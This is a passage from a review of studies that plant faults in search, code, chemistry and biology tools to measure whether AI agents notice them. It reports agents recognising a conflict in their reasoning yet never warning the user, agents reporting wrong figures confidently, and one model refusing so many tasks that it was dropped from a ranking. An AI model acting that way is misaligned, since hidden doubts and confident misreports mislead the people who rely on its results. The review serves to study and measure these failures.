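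Tao and Yin had much more success scoring re-checks. Their two annotators agreed on all 240 traces in one packet. They looked for a new tool action that came after the fault and produced evidence relevant to the task. Adeniji and colleagues had asked whether the agent "genuinely" verified the result, which requires a judgment about purpose. Tao and Yin's narrower label is easier to apply but may give credit for an action the agent would have taken anyway.

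Tao and Yin found disclosure harder to score. The same annotators agreed in 86% of traces on whether the agent had identified an anomaly, but their kappa was 0.09. In a separate set of 120 traces, the automatic scorer found only 3% of the anomaly reports that people had identified. An automatic disclosure rate of zero may therefore be due more to the scorer missing reports than to the agent failing to make them.

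Correct answers can be hard to score. Tao and Yin's original scorer missed 64 of the 193 answers that people judged correct in the 240-trace packet. After repairs, it matched human judgments in 96% of 200 new traces, but six of the eight remaining errors affected agents told to verify an earlier answer. On 20 tasks with planted faults, the scorer gave those agents a success rate of 80%, while people gave them 100%. Despite its high overall agreement with people, the scorer could therefore have made the verification method look much worse than it was.

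### What automated judges can find

Reading thousands of traces is slow, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge. This works well for narrow questions about the answer. Yang and colleagues' judge matched the majority human label on whether the agent adopted a planted claim in 98.5% of 200 web-search cases and in 94.4% of 126 cases where an agent relied on another model's summary. The planted claims differed clearly from the true ones, and the judge only had to check the final text for them.

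Kaynar and colleagues had two language models score the same 216 runs and found that the models agreed more often on a narrow question than on a broad one. The models first sorted each run into a broad behavioral category, such as retrying in a loop, drifting from the goal or fabricating an answer. They chose the same category in 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). They then compared each final answer with the truth and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. On this narrower question they agreed in 94% of runs (kappa 0.91).

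This is a good reason to base the main score on the answer. But two models from the same company can share a misunderstanding, so a high kappa doesn't prove that their grades are right. The grades also leave out how the agent reached its answer, so runs 2 and 3 of the invented example would both count as correct. An agent that saved its result to a file and reported only that it had saved it would count as an honest failure, even if the file contained the right number.

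Judging adoption at any step of a trace is harder. SSCBench compared several automated judges with human labels for 120 runs with planted faults, and added 40 clean runs. The table includes AgentRx, a system that diagnoses failures from traces.

| Judge | Adoptions it found | Adoption verdicts that were right | Wrong verdicts when the agent resisted the fault | Wrong verdicts in clean runs | First adoption located exactly |
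|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the trace | 56% | 75% | 15 of 22 | 3 of 39 | 34% |
| Same, with a description of the fault and its counterevidence | 83% | 81% | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 | 49% |
| AgentRx, adapted to the task | 82% | 82% | 16 of 30 | 8 of 39 | 51% |
| Rules derived from clean databases | 84% | 72% | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 | 0% |

*The denominators vary because the judges did not always give a verdict.*

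Human reviewers judged adoption consistently, with a kappa of 0.97 before they discussed any disagreements. The judges' worst errors came in runs where the agent met a fault and resisted it. The better-informed language model wrongly reported adoption in 16 of 20 such runs, but in only 5 of 32 clean ones. It seems to have detected the fault in the trace and then counted it as adoption by the agent.

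These errors could hide a real difference between agents. Suppose a judge detects 83% of true adoptions and wrongly reports adoption in 80% of runs where the agent resisted. An agent that adopts 90% of faults would have a measured rate of about 83%, and one that adopts 10% would have a measured rate of about 80%. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they show why testing a judge only on clean runs doesn't validate it.

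The judges' detection rates also depended on what the trace contained. The adapted AgentRx detected 93% of adoptions when the agent had seen counterevidence before using the affected fact, but only 9% when the agent never saw any. Without a visible contradiction, the judge probably had little evidence that the fact was wrong. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the judge the log of true and delivered outputs, which the agent never sees.

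False success messages pose a similar problem because the evidence that they are false may be in a file or database. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested automated judges on 637 pairs of faulty and clean records of personal-assistant work. Their judge, Sauron, searches both the trace and the final state of the files and data, then checks each claim against its source. Two other judges normally use less evidence. Autorubric reads only the agent's final response, and Gandalf inspects only the final state.

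| Judge | Faulty records flagged | Clean records flagged | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −17 |
| Autorubric with the full trace | 84% | 13% | 71 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 9 |
| Gandalf with the full trace | 74% | 7% | 67 |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 95 |

Judges that read only the final response did worse than guessing. Reading the full trace helped greatly overall, but not when a tool reported a change it had not made. On those faults, Autorubric and Gandalf with the full trace flagged clean records more often than faulty ones, while Sauron flagged every faulty record and no clean ones. Sanayei and colleagues took all the records from a single agent, so the exact scores may not carry over to chemistry. But it should still be true there that a judge can't tell whether a job ran if it sees only a message reporting that it did.

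### What to report and which traces to read

The safest main result to report is the correct-answer rate together with the adoption rate, each with its count of exposed runs. The disclosure rate belongs next to the false-alarm rate, and the re-check rate in faulty runs belongs next to the rate in clean runs. Silent corrections need their own line because they would otherwise be counted only as correct answers.

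Adeniji and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence behind every automatic label, along with a note on whether the run was cut short and whether the label could apply. They also store human corrections beside the automatic labels instead of overwriting them, so readers can see how often the detector was wrong. Undecided cases need a separate count, because when it is unclear whether an agent's last visible step used the faulty value, counting the run as "no adoption" would make the agent look better than the evidence supports.

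It also helps to ask the people who read the traces simple factual questions. "Which energy did the agent use for B?", "Did it run B again?" and "What did it tell the chemist?" are easier to answer consistently than "Did the agent verify the result?" The evaluator can then combine the answers into labels, and can change a label's definition without asking anyone to read the traces again.

Readers should see a random sample that includes runs the detector did not flag, because a sample of flagged runs can't reveal what the detector misses. At least two people should label it without seeing the automatic labels or each other's. The sample can't be tiny: even with 81 traces, the 95% interval for the re-check label's agreement ran from 73% to 90%. Beyond that sample, the most informative traces are:

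- correct answers after a fault with no re-check and no disclosure, which may be silent corrections or runs where the fault didn't matter;
- runs with many repeated calls, where a loop can look like checking;
- runs in which the agent re-checked and still adopted the fault, to see what the re-check returned;
- alarms in clean runs, which may have found a natural error;
- runs that ended without an answer, to separate a deliberate refusal from a step limit or a server failure.

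## Results with scientific tools

Few researchers have planted faults in scientific tools or data and then scored whether an agent noticed. Most of the results come from biology, and others come from one chemistry database and one set of programs that check crystal structures. Agents usually caught gross damage, but they almost never questioned a plausible number without a visible sign that something was wrong. They also often recognized a problem but carried on as if it hardly mattered.

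### Corrupted files in ten bioinformatics pipelines

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent ten biological data analyses to carry out from start to finish, such as finding the mutation behind a family's cystic fibrosis. The agent was GPT-5.2 running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line program for coding agents. To test robustness, the researchers corrupted some of each task's input files, ran the agent once per task, and read the traces to see whether it flagged the damage. It did in seven of the ten tasks.

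| Task | Planted damage | Flagged | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six analyses of raw sequencing reads | About 90% of the letters changed to "N" (unknown) and all quality scores set to the minimum | All six | One run stopped early, three worked around the damage, and one went on until a tool failed |
| Muscle cells before and after exercise | Every entry in the table of counts changed to 777 | Yes | Stopped |
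| Three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease | One table of gene-activity results filled with constant values | No | Carried on |
| Four bacterial genomes | 1,600 extra "A"s inserted at random places | No | Carried on |
| Family with cystic fibrosis | Scrambled metadata | No | Carried on and gave a wrong answer |

*The paper does not describe how the sixth run on sequencing reads continued.*

The total of seven catches overstates the agent's vigilance, because six involved the same crude damage, reads made up mostly of unknown letters. Such reads are nearly useless and often make programs fail, so this damage is close to a fault that produces an explicit error. The agent caught only one of the four other kinds of damage.

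Two of the misses should have been easy to avoid. In the mouse task, the agent accepted a results table with an implausible distribution that a biologist would have distrusted at a glance. In the cystic fibrosis task, the scrambled metadata contradicted instructions the agent had from the start. In the muscle-cell task, the agent correctly recognized that the counts were corrupt and did not analyze them. Oddly, it caught constant values there but missed them in the mouse table, though this may be chance because each task was run only once.

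The agent caught the fault in seven of ten tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 89%. That interval is too narrow because it treats the tasks as independent, and six of them shared a fault. The model tested is about a year old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Fa and colleagues did not report how often the agent called intact files corrupt, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

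The agent may have tended to continue partly because its instructions told it to derive missing or ambiguous inputs with other tools. It also had internet access, and if it found the reads unusable and downloaded a reference file instead, it was arguably following those instructions. The biologist would still need to know about the substitution. The researchers counted a flag anywhere in the agent's messages, which is a weaker standard than disclosure in the final report.

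In a separate condition, the researchers left the real inputs intact and added decoy files. The agent used a decoy in two of ten tasks. In one, it loaded every file with a certain ending, so it included an *E. coli* genome in a comparison of other bacteria. In the other, it searched for bacteria in a database of viruses.

### Data defects and tool traps with newer models

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the first level of the benchmark, agents judge whether a dataset is fit for analysis in 79 tasks built on real public data from eight areas of biology. The researchers planted a problem in 64 of the tasks. Another seven contain data that look odd for a legitimate reason, and eight are clean. The instructions are the same whether or not the data have a problem.

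Most of the defects leave a clue in the files:

| Planted defect | Available clue |
|---|---|
| A female patient's sample labeled as male | High activity of XIST, a gene active in females, and none from genes on the Y chromosome |
| Metadata that describe human data as mouse data | Human gene identifiers |
| Gene-activity values off by a factor of about 100 | Columns that should add up to a million do not |
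| Frequencies entered as percentages | Values above 1 |
| A protein position shifted by one | The position holds isoleucine where the task specifies leucine |
| Genetic effects with reversed signs | None in the file, so the right response is to ask for outside evidence |

Agents earned more credit for correctly diagnosing the defect and choosing a suitable remedy than for only noticing that something was wrong. They earned full credit for accepting clean data and lost credit for raising unsupported alarms about it.

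| Model | Credit on defective data | Credit on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77 | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 25 |

*Out of 100.*

GPT-6 Astra handled defects best, but only the much older GPT-4.1 did worse on clean data. The eight models correctly accepted clean data in just 19 of 64 evaluations. Astra accepted one of its eight clean datasets, and Opus 5 accepted five. Astra earned 91 points for correct diagnoses and remedies, which it would not have earned by flagging every dataset indiscriminately. But a biologist who relied on it would spend a lot of time investigating clean data.

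With only eight clean datasets, the gap between one and five could be chance. Huang and colleagues also ranked the models separately in each area of biology and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random rankings would average about 0.13. The rankings for detecting defects scored 0.55, but those for accepting clean data scored only 0.15. A model's false alarms in one area therefore barely predict how it will behave in another. Some of the alarms may have been correct, since real public data can contain defects that nobody planted.

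These agents were assigned to vet data, so the first level resembles Sun and colleagues' accept/reject test, where models did much better than when they had to use the calculator's result. Agents would probably notice fewer of the same defects while working on something else.

The second level is closer to ordinary work. Agents carry out an analysis, and in 78 of the 102 tasks the researchers set a trap in the data, the tool or the statistics. One task uses a program that finds regions of DNA carrying a chemical mark. Its default setting suits narrow regions, but this mark covers broad ones. The program runs successfully and returns a list that looks complete but breaks the regions into fragments and understates their total size. In another task, an annotation falsely labels a disease-causing variant as benign, and the agent can find the correct classification in the reference data provided.

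Agents fully recognized the problem in 425 of the 624 evaluations with a trap, or 68%. In 126 of those 425, or 30%, they received only half credit for reflecting the problem in their conclusions. This share ranged from 19% for Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. So even when a model from late 2026 spots a faulty output, there is a considerable chance that it will draw stronger conclusions than the remaining evidence supports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused so many tasks that the researchers left it out of the ranking.

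At the third level, it can be hard to say what counts as noticing. In some tasks, the researchers reversed or rescaled a well-known biological relationship and rebuilt the supporting statistics to match. In 92% of eligible cases, Kimi K3 built a hypothesis on the evidence that contradicted its expectations, while Astra always declined to. Huang and colleagues treat such evidence as a possible discovery and give full marks only to agents that propose a hypothesis. If the same numbers had come from a broken tool, Astra's refusal would have been the better response. Because the altered statistics are consistent with each other, the agent can't tell from its evidence whether it is looking at a discovery or a tool failure.

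### Wrong energies from a chemistry database

The published test closest to the running example is the second task of Adeniji and colleagues, in which an agent answers 280 questions about 22 molecules. Some require a single energy, many require the difference between two, and 16 require a reaction energy that takes three to six lookups. One tool converts a molecule's name into a text code for its structure, another retrieves a calculated property, and the third is the calculator from their experiment that produced the silent corrections described earlier.

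Each call again had a 15% chance of a fault. A faulty lookup either returned the value for a neighboring temperature, method or molecule, or shifted the correct value by 0.5% to 3%. For an energy of −46.2465 electronvolts, a shift of that size is an error of about 20 to 130 kilojoules per mole. The researchers set the scoring tolerance so that every such error would count as wrong.

| Model | No faults | Random faults | First lookup correct | First lookup wrong | Wrong lookups used | Wrong calculator results used |
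|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.6 | 66.4 | 79.2 | 3.2 | 155 of 156 | 62 of 62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 68.6 | 81.9 | 4.3 | 156 of 159 | 42 of 58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.2 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 143 of 147 | 40 of 53 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 93.6 | 65.5 | 79.6 | 2.9 | 159 of 172 | 14 of 60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.3 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 2.2 | 68 of 68 | 6 of 27 |

*The first four columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers. The last two count only cases where the trace shows which value the agent used. Figures for gpt-oss-20b exclude the many runs that failed because of server errors.*

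Agents used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 decidable cases (97%) and repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. When the first lookup was wrong, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4% for every model. The models differed much less on lookups than on arithmetic.

The experiment's settings don't support Adeniji and colleagues' explanation that a retrieved energy "offers nothing to check against", which would make the lack of checking a structural limit instead of a lapse. An agent could have checked the energy with one or two more quick lookups. As noted earlier, the faults were independent from call to call, and the paper's appendix gives no rule that makes a fault persist. A second lookup therefore had an 85% chance of exposing the discrepancy, and the chance that a second and a third would both be correct was 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.

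Still, the agents had little reason to repeat the lookup. A database normally returns the same number every time, and nobody had told them that this one was unreliable. A sensible chemist might not have repeated it either. The 97% therefore shows how completely these agents trust a plausible number by default, but not that they would ignore a contradiction, because they almost never saw one.

Agents could have caught wrong calculator results in chemistry without looking anything up, because they had typed in the numbers themselves. They still used the wrong result in 164 of 260 decidable cases, or 63%, compared with 11% for the same five models on arithmetic. For example, if an agent subtracts −30.1000 from −46.2465 and the calculator returns −16.9538, rounding the inputs gives about −16.1, which is enough to expose the mistake. gpt-oss-120b repeated 270 of 413 faulty calculations on arithmetic,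 but in chemistry it repeated none and used all 62 wrong results it received.

Adeniji and colleagues are cautious about the size of this change, because the numbers were longer and the calculator's errors were typically 5% instead of one or two units. But the direction of the change is convincing. An agent that checks simple sums may stop checking harder ones, where it most needs the tool.

Faults in the name search did less damage. The four models that called the search tool regularly used a wrong molecule in only 10% to 21% of decidable cases. But they mostly bypassed the fault without noticing it, by giving the molecule's name directly to the lookup tool.

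No human checked the labels for the chemistry runs, but the sharp drop in accuracy after a wrong first lookup supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on those labels. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. All five have openly released weights, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Nobody has published the same test on those stronger models.

### When the agent gets a clue and a cheap check

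Agents did much better in a test by Chen and colleagues, who corrupted crystal-structure programs. Every faulty batch had an unusual rejection count, and a rerun returned the correct verdict. The researchers' full system, which reviews the results after each program and again at the end, reached a balanced accuracy of 92%. A simpler agent with the same tools, which decided for itself what to check, reached 82%. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, and the full system scored about the same with GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3.

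The test had only nine faulty batches, so consistently failing one lowers an agent's score by 5.6 points, and the gap between the two agents is about two batches. The simpler agent failed mostly when the check had accepted bad structures, and did better when it had rejected good ones, probably because a rejection gives an agent more reason to look again. An energy of −80.260 for B likewise gives an agent no obvious reason to recheck it.

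Two other baselines help to explain the result. A model that received the same counts but couldn't use tools missed almost all the faults, so the counts weren't enough without a way to investigate them. A fixed rule that reran any program with an unusual count raised false alarms on many unaltered batches.

### Planted datasets and papers

*DISCERN* and *BioAgent Bench* tested agents on damaged files they had been told to use. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) covers false datasets that research agents come across while gathering data. In 450 runs, agents flagged the false data 6% of the time (95% interval 4% to 9%). The rate was 3% with a minimal prompt, 9% with a targeted prompt and 6% with a prompt asking for a critical approach. These differences could be due to chance, and no combination of agent and prompt had a rate above 14%.

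The behavior in individual runs is more worrying than the average. Some agents claimed the false dataset had signs of reliability that it lacked. Others invented explanations for its surprising results or questioned the methods behind the existing dataset. A conflict between two sources is normally a useful clue, but some agents trusted the wrong one. The false data was deliberately forged, so the low rate may not apply to ordinary database errors.

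Agents find more when their only job is to look for mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked language models and two commercial tools to review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. Together the systems found 93. Litvak had made the other seven errors by deleting information instead of changing it, and Kaynar and colleagues' agents had similar trouble with partial data.

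*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a related experiment with research code, in which researchers inserted 36 errors into a machine-learning paper that an agent had written. They then compared human reviewers who had only the paper and code with reviewers who could also question audit agents. The experiment tests whether audit agents help reviewers after the work is finished, not whether a coding agent notices a false result while its own experiment is running.

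### Fields with no published score

No published study appears to have planted a fault in a running quantum chemistry calculation and scored whether an agent noticed. In Adeniji and colleagues' study, the energies came from a stored table, so the agents had no convergence log or output file to inspect. *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection* (2026) plants faults in code for self-consistent-field calculations, the iterative method behind the running example, but it does so to compare an original program with a version rewritten by a language model, and no agent judges the output.

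There also seems to be no such score for molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms, or for astronomy. *MDGYM* (2026) tests agents on molecular dynamics tasks and classifies their failures, but it doesn't plant any faults. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a fixed rule caught a faulty merge that had inflated a table of geomagnetic measurements 260-fold. That error was accidental, and the rule ran as ordinary code without a language model.

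Huang and colleagues extended their benchmark to physics data from calorimetry (the measurement of heat) and nuclear decay. On average, agents vetted these data about as well as the biological data but did worse at verifying analyses. Because the datasets were recorded, agents could not take new measurements, as they could with a live instrument.

*Words to World* (2026) comes closest to testing whether agents notice failed scientific tools. In its simulated biology laboratory, devices can fail on a schedule hidden from the agent. The agent sees the laboratory through cameras, chooses one operation at a time, and must gather new evidence after an uncertain result before trying again. This would be a good setting for measuring how often agents detect faults, but there appears to be no published detection rate for planted faults in simulated or real laboratory instruments.

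*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) cites an experiment with diamond-based quantum sensors in which an agent could miss how a leftover calibration error affected the next measurement. The researchers who ran that experiment called for a benchmark of this problem. The microscopy paper adds that an agent can read only the measurements an instrument provides. Such a benchmark would therefore need careful design, since some planted calibration errors could be impossible to notice.

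## Results with search, code and database tools

Researchers have tested agents more widely with everyday tools than with scientific ones. A model can often answer a factual question or do a sum without a tool, so an evaluator can see whether it abandons a correct answer when a tool contradicts it. Evaluators can rarely make this comparison when the tool calculates the energy of a molecule.

### Wrong answers from search, summaries and code

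Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools. In the search task, agents answered 418 factual questions by searching the web with their own queries. In the code task, they solved the 300 arithmetic problems described earlier by writing and running Python. In the third task, they summarized documents using a sub-agent, a second language model that reads one document and reports back. The 45 documents were famous papers, nineteenth-century novels and papers too recent for any of the models to know. Each report was five sentences long and came without the source text. One false report described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

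| Tool and planted error | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Search: a plausible wrong answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Search: an invented name or implausible value | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Search: the answer to an unrelated question | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Sub-agent: a main claim replaced with a false one | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent: a false claim added | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code: numbers wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
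| Code: numbers wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

*Mean percentages for the 14 models. Override is adoption on items that the model answers correctly without the tool.*

The 68.0% for search overstates how careless the agents were. On average, the models could answer only 54.7% of the questions without searching, and the researchers had removed the correct answer from the search results. An agent that knows nothing about a recent event has good reason to believe a plausible result. Even the override rate includes questions about facts that change, where a sensible agent might suspect its memory is out of date, but the rate was still 54% for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading corrupted results.

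The code task gives the clearest evidence of excessive trust. The models solved 85.3% of the problems without the tool, but their override rate was only two points below their adoption rate, so being able to solve a problem did little to stop them from adopting a wrong result. GPT-OSS-120B solved 89% of the problems without the tool but adopted the wrong result in 59% of runs on the problems it could solve.

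The sub-agent figures are harder to interpret because an agent can avoid adopting a false claim by leaving it out of its summary. Six of the models conveyed the main claim in only 68% of cases when they received correct reports, so some of the apparent resistance to false claims was probably omission.

No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 5% of the milder code errors but 68% of the plausible search errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate for search, at 41%.

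Most of these models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These four models had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%, which shows that larger models also give up correct answers. Each model attempted each question once, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%, so the test is too small to rank them.

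Errors from several tools can also combine. In another test, six models looked up a literary fact and then used it in a calculation, much as a chemistry agent looks up energies and subtracts them. They answered more than 98% of the 54 problems correctly when the tools worked, but only 20% to 26% when both tools returned plausible errors.

The highest adoption rate, 94.7%, came from a test in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a false reading report. The override rate was 91.9%, but some of the correct answers that the report overrode were probably lucky guesses, because the models got only 40% right without the report and guessing among four options would give 25%.

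### Which errors agents accept

In the code task, the sign of the wrong number mattered more than the size of the error. Agents adopted 56% of the milder errors that kept the correct sign, but only 15% of those that reversed it. The overall rate of 35.5% is roughly the average of the two, so an evaluator who reverses half of the signs will get a much lower adoption rate than one who reverses none.

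The type of calculation mattered as well:

| Operation | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 13 |
| Modulo (the remainder after division) | 16 | 16 |
| Division | 37 | 36 |
| Multiplication | 43 | 42 |
| Exponentiation | 48 | 44 |
| Logarithm | 57 | 58 |

*Percentages for the milder code errors, all models together.*

The agents adopted far fewer wrong sums than wrong logarithms, and a sum is easier to check roughly. The two columns are nearly identical, so the pattern can't be due to models being unable to do the harder operations. GPT-OSS-120B adopted the wrong logarithm in every run, even when the sign was reversed.

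In the search task, agents seem to have checked mainly whether an answer was of the right kind. They rarely accepted unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, but they accepted invented names and implausible values about three times as often. A slightly wrong energy value would pass such a check.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the information comes from a tool. They gave six models the same kinds of plausible errors, presented as a tool result, as something the user had found, or as text under a "Context" heading.

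| Source of the error | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 75 | 39 | 40 |
| User | 77 | 37 | 2 |
| "Context" heading | 83 | 37 | 4 |

*Percentage adopted.*

Models accepted 40% of wrong calculations from a tool but almost none from the user. Greater trust in tools than in people is only one possible explanation. The code prompt told agents to use the tool to solve the problem, and the agents had written the code themselves, so they had some reason to trust its output if the code was correct. The source made little difference in the other two tasks, where models often couldn't produce the answer alone.

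### Silent faults in longer tasks

Kraishan tested whether agents notice a fault in the middle of a longer job. The 24 tasks used simulated tools such as a file system, a trading account and a ticketing system, and each fault occurred once. The agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the silent ones. The direction of this gap is clear, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for silent faults runs from 46% to 71%.

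The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a standard model from the same family. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying. They noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than the standard models. They were 10 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but no more likely to recover. Yang and colleagues, however, found that reasoning usually reduced adoption. For Qwen3-235B, it cut adoption of the milder code errors from 38% to 19%.

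These results may be compatible because the two studies scored different things. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote something that showed it, while the adoption rate depends on the final answer. A reasoning model could reject more wrong values but mention fewer of them. The tasks also differed, and three pairs of models are too few for a firm conclusion.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured recovery separately for four kinds of fault. A fault either produces an error message or returns a well-formed but wrong result, and it is either temporary or permanent. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools for work such as travel booking and shopping. In three quarters of the tasks, the agent can reach the goal by more than one route. Agents recover if they retry after a temporary fault, switch to another route, or stop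 when no route remains.

| | Error message | Wrong result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | 81 | 28 | 54 |
| Permanent fault | 38 | 18 | 21 |

*Percentage of exposed runs with a recovery, averaged over nine models that had a warning about tool failures. The gaps come from unrounded figures.*

The average gap is 37 points. It is smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents already recovered poorly from permanent error messages, so silent faults had less room to lower recovery further. The figures also combine two abilities, since an agent has to notice a silent fault before it can look for another way to complete the task.

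Agents in ToolMaze did worse when a fault came without an error message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks with working tools, 49% when a tool temporarily returned an error message and 6% when it temporarily returned a wrong result. But in Kraishan's tests, a silent fault barely changed how often agents reached the same final state as in a clean run. The two benchmarks define success differently. Kraishan compared the final state of the files and accounts, which can be correct even if the agent reports a wrong number. In ToolMaze, the agent had to get past the faulty result.

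Among six models with openly released weights, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in ordinary task success but only a 5-point rise in recovery. The models came from several developers and differed in more than size, so the exact ratio between the two gains means little.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents sometimes adopt a value even though their reasoning shows that they doubt it. Yang and colleagues took runs in which two Qwen3 models had adopted a milder code error and used another model to check the final reasoning. The smaller model mentioned some conflict in 88% of these runs and the correct value in 73%, but it didn't warn the user in any of its 355 answers. The larger one mentioned a conflict in 96% of runs and warned the user in 7%.

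The definition of a conflict included complaints about rounding or formatting, so the models may have recognized the planted error less than nine times out of ten. But the correct value often appeared in the reasoning before the model gave the wrong one. The two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4% and 14% of code runs. This comparison is weak because their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, which can leave out doubts.

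Across the search and code tasks, agents warned the user in 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted error. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, and without it the rate was 1.5%. Most agents made more tool calls when the results were corrupted, which suggests that they had noticed something odd.

Agents expressed far less doubt in *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which altered the information they rely on in professional and office tasks. The researchers removed, added or falsified material in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. They read 30 traces in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it identified a problem but stopped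 without asking the user about it. In 13 of the 30, the agent's first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

In one traced episode, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The researchers had deleted the 17.1 from the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The request also hinted at the missing number by mentioning the buyer's multiples. The agent searched the deck only for the 466, multiplied it by 4.5 and confidently reported $2,097 million.

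Xu and colleagues selected only failed runs, so the figure of 27 out of 30 isn't a rate of missed faults. The sample excludes any run in which the agent noticed the alteration and still solved the task. All 30 runs also came from the model whose performance fell the most on one of the two benchmarks. The researchers altered what agents read about a task and its tools, not the live tool output.

This may explain why the traces differ so much from those of the Qwen3 models. A model can detect a wrong sum by recomputing it, but little prompts it to check its own instructions. Small falsehoods were especially damaging here too. When Xu and colleagues rewrote a tool's description, the success rate of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, fell by 21 points, compared with 5 points when they removed a tool. A missing tool is obvious, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error message. The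 groups had only 19 cases each and covered different tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Why agents trust faulty output

One explanation is that models give tools too much weight compared with their own answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, express this mathematically. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer before using a tool, and q the probability supported by the tool's evidence. Their formula combines the two as log-odds, where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]:

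logit(r) = logit(p) + λ[logit(q) − logit(p)].

Here r is the revised probability and λ is the weight on the tool, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (follow it completely). Suppose the tool's evidence gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and λ is 0.5. A model that started at 30% moves up to 44%, but one that started at 90% drops to 79%. The best weight is zero when a model's own support for the correct answer is at least as strong as the support it can expect from the tool.

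The researchers tested this with Python and Wikipedia tools that worked normally. In 70,591 cases, the tool's estimated support for the correct answer was at least as strong as the main model's (Qwen3-Coder-30B). Using the tool in these cases raised the probability of the correct answer by 23 points on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one only 0.5% of the time. In the other 13,756 cases, the model's own support was stronger, and using the tool lowered the probability by 11 points and turned a right answer into a wrong one 15.2% of the time. Deferring to the tool was therefore better in about five out of six cases.

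Some of the harm is a statistical effect, because a model that starts out nearly certain of the correct answer has little room to become more certain. To estimate this effect, Zhao and colleagues randomly reassigned the changes in belief among similar questions. The probability of the correct answer fell from above 50% to below it in 10% of the reassigned data, compared with 15% of the real data, so the statistical effect doesn't explain all of the harm.

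An agent can't apply the rule directly because it doesn't know which answer is correct. A model that is confidently wrong should also defer to the tool. Some failures after a tool call aren't caused by bad output. In one case, a model had correctly chosen an option stating that two expressions for a number were both valid. A Python check confirmed that they were equal, but the model then switched to an option that gave only the number. Human reviewers found that the model had misread correct evidence in about 15% of 240 wrong traces.

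Zhao and colleagues also showed three models the same misleading clue in different forms. Models abandoned a correct answer in 50% of cases when the clue came as tool output, 44% when it came as context and 69% when it came as a reflection. These rates are unusually high because the researchers had selected cases in which the clue had already done harm. But they are evidence against the idea that the word "tool" is the main reason models abandon correct answers.

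Agents may also accept wrong output because they often don't know what output to expect. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents adopted 24% of false claims about famous papers and 55% of those about papers too new for them to know. For search, adoption rose from 60% for facts that never change to 77% for facts that change quickly. An agent can recognize an error message without knowing what the answer should be, so this explanation fits the gap between loud and silent faults. But it can't explain why agents accept wrong results for sums they can do themselves.

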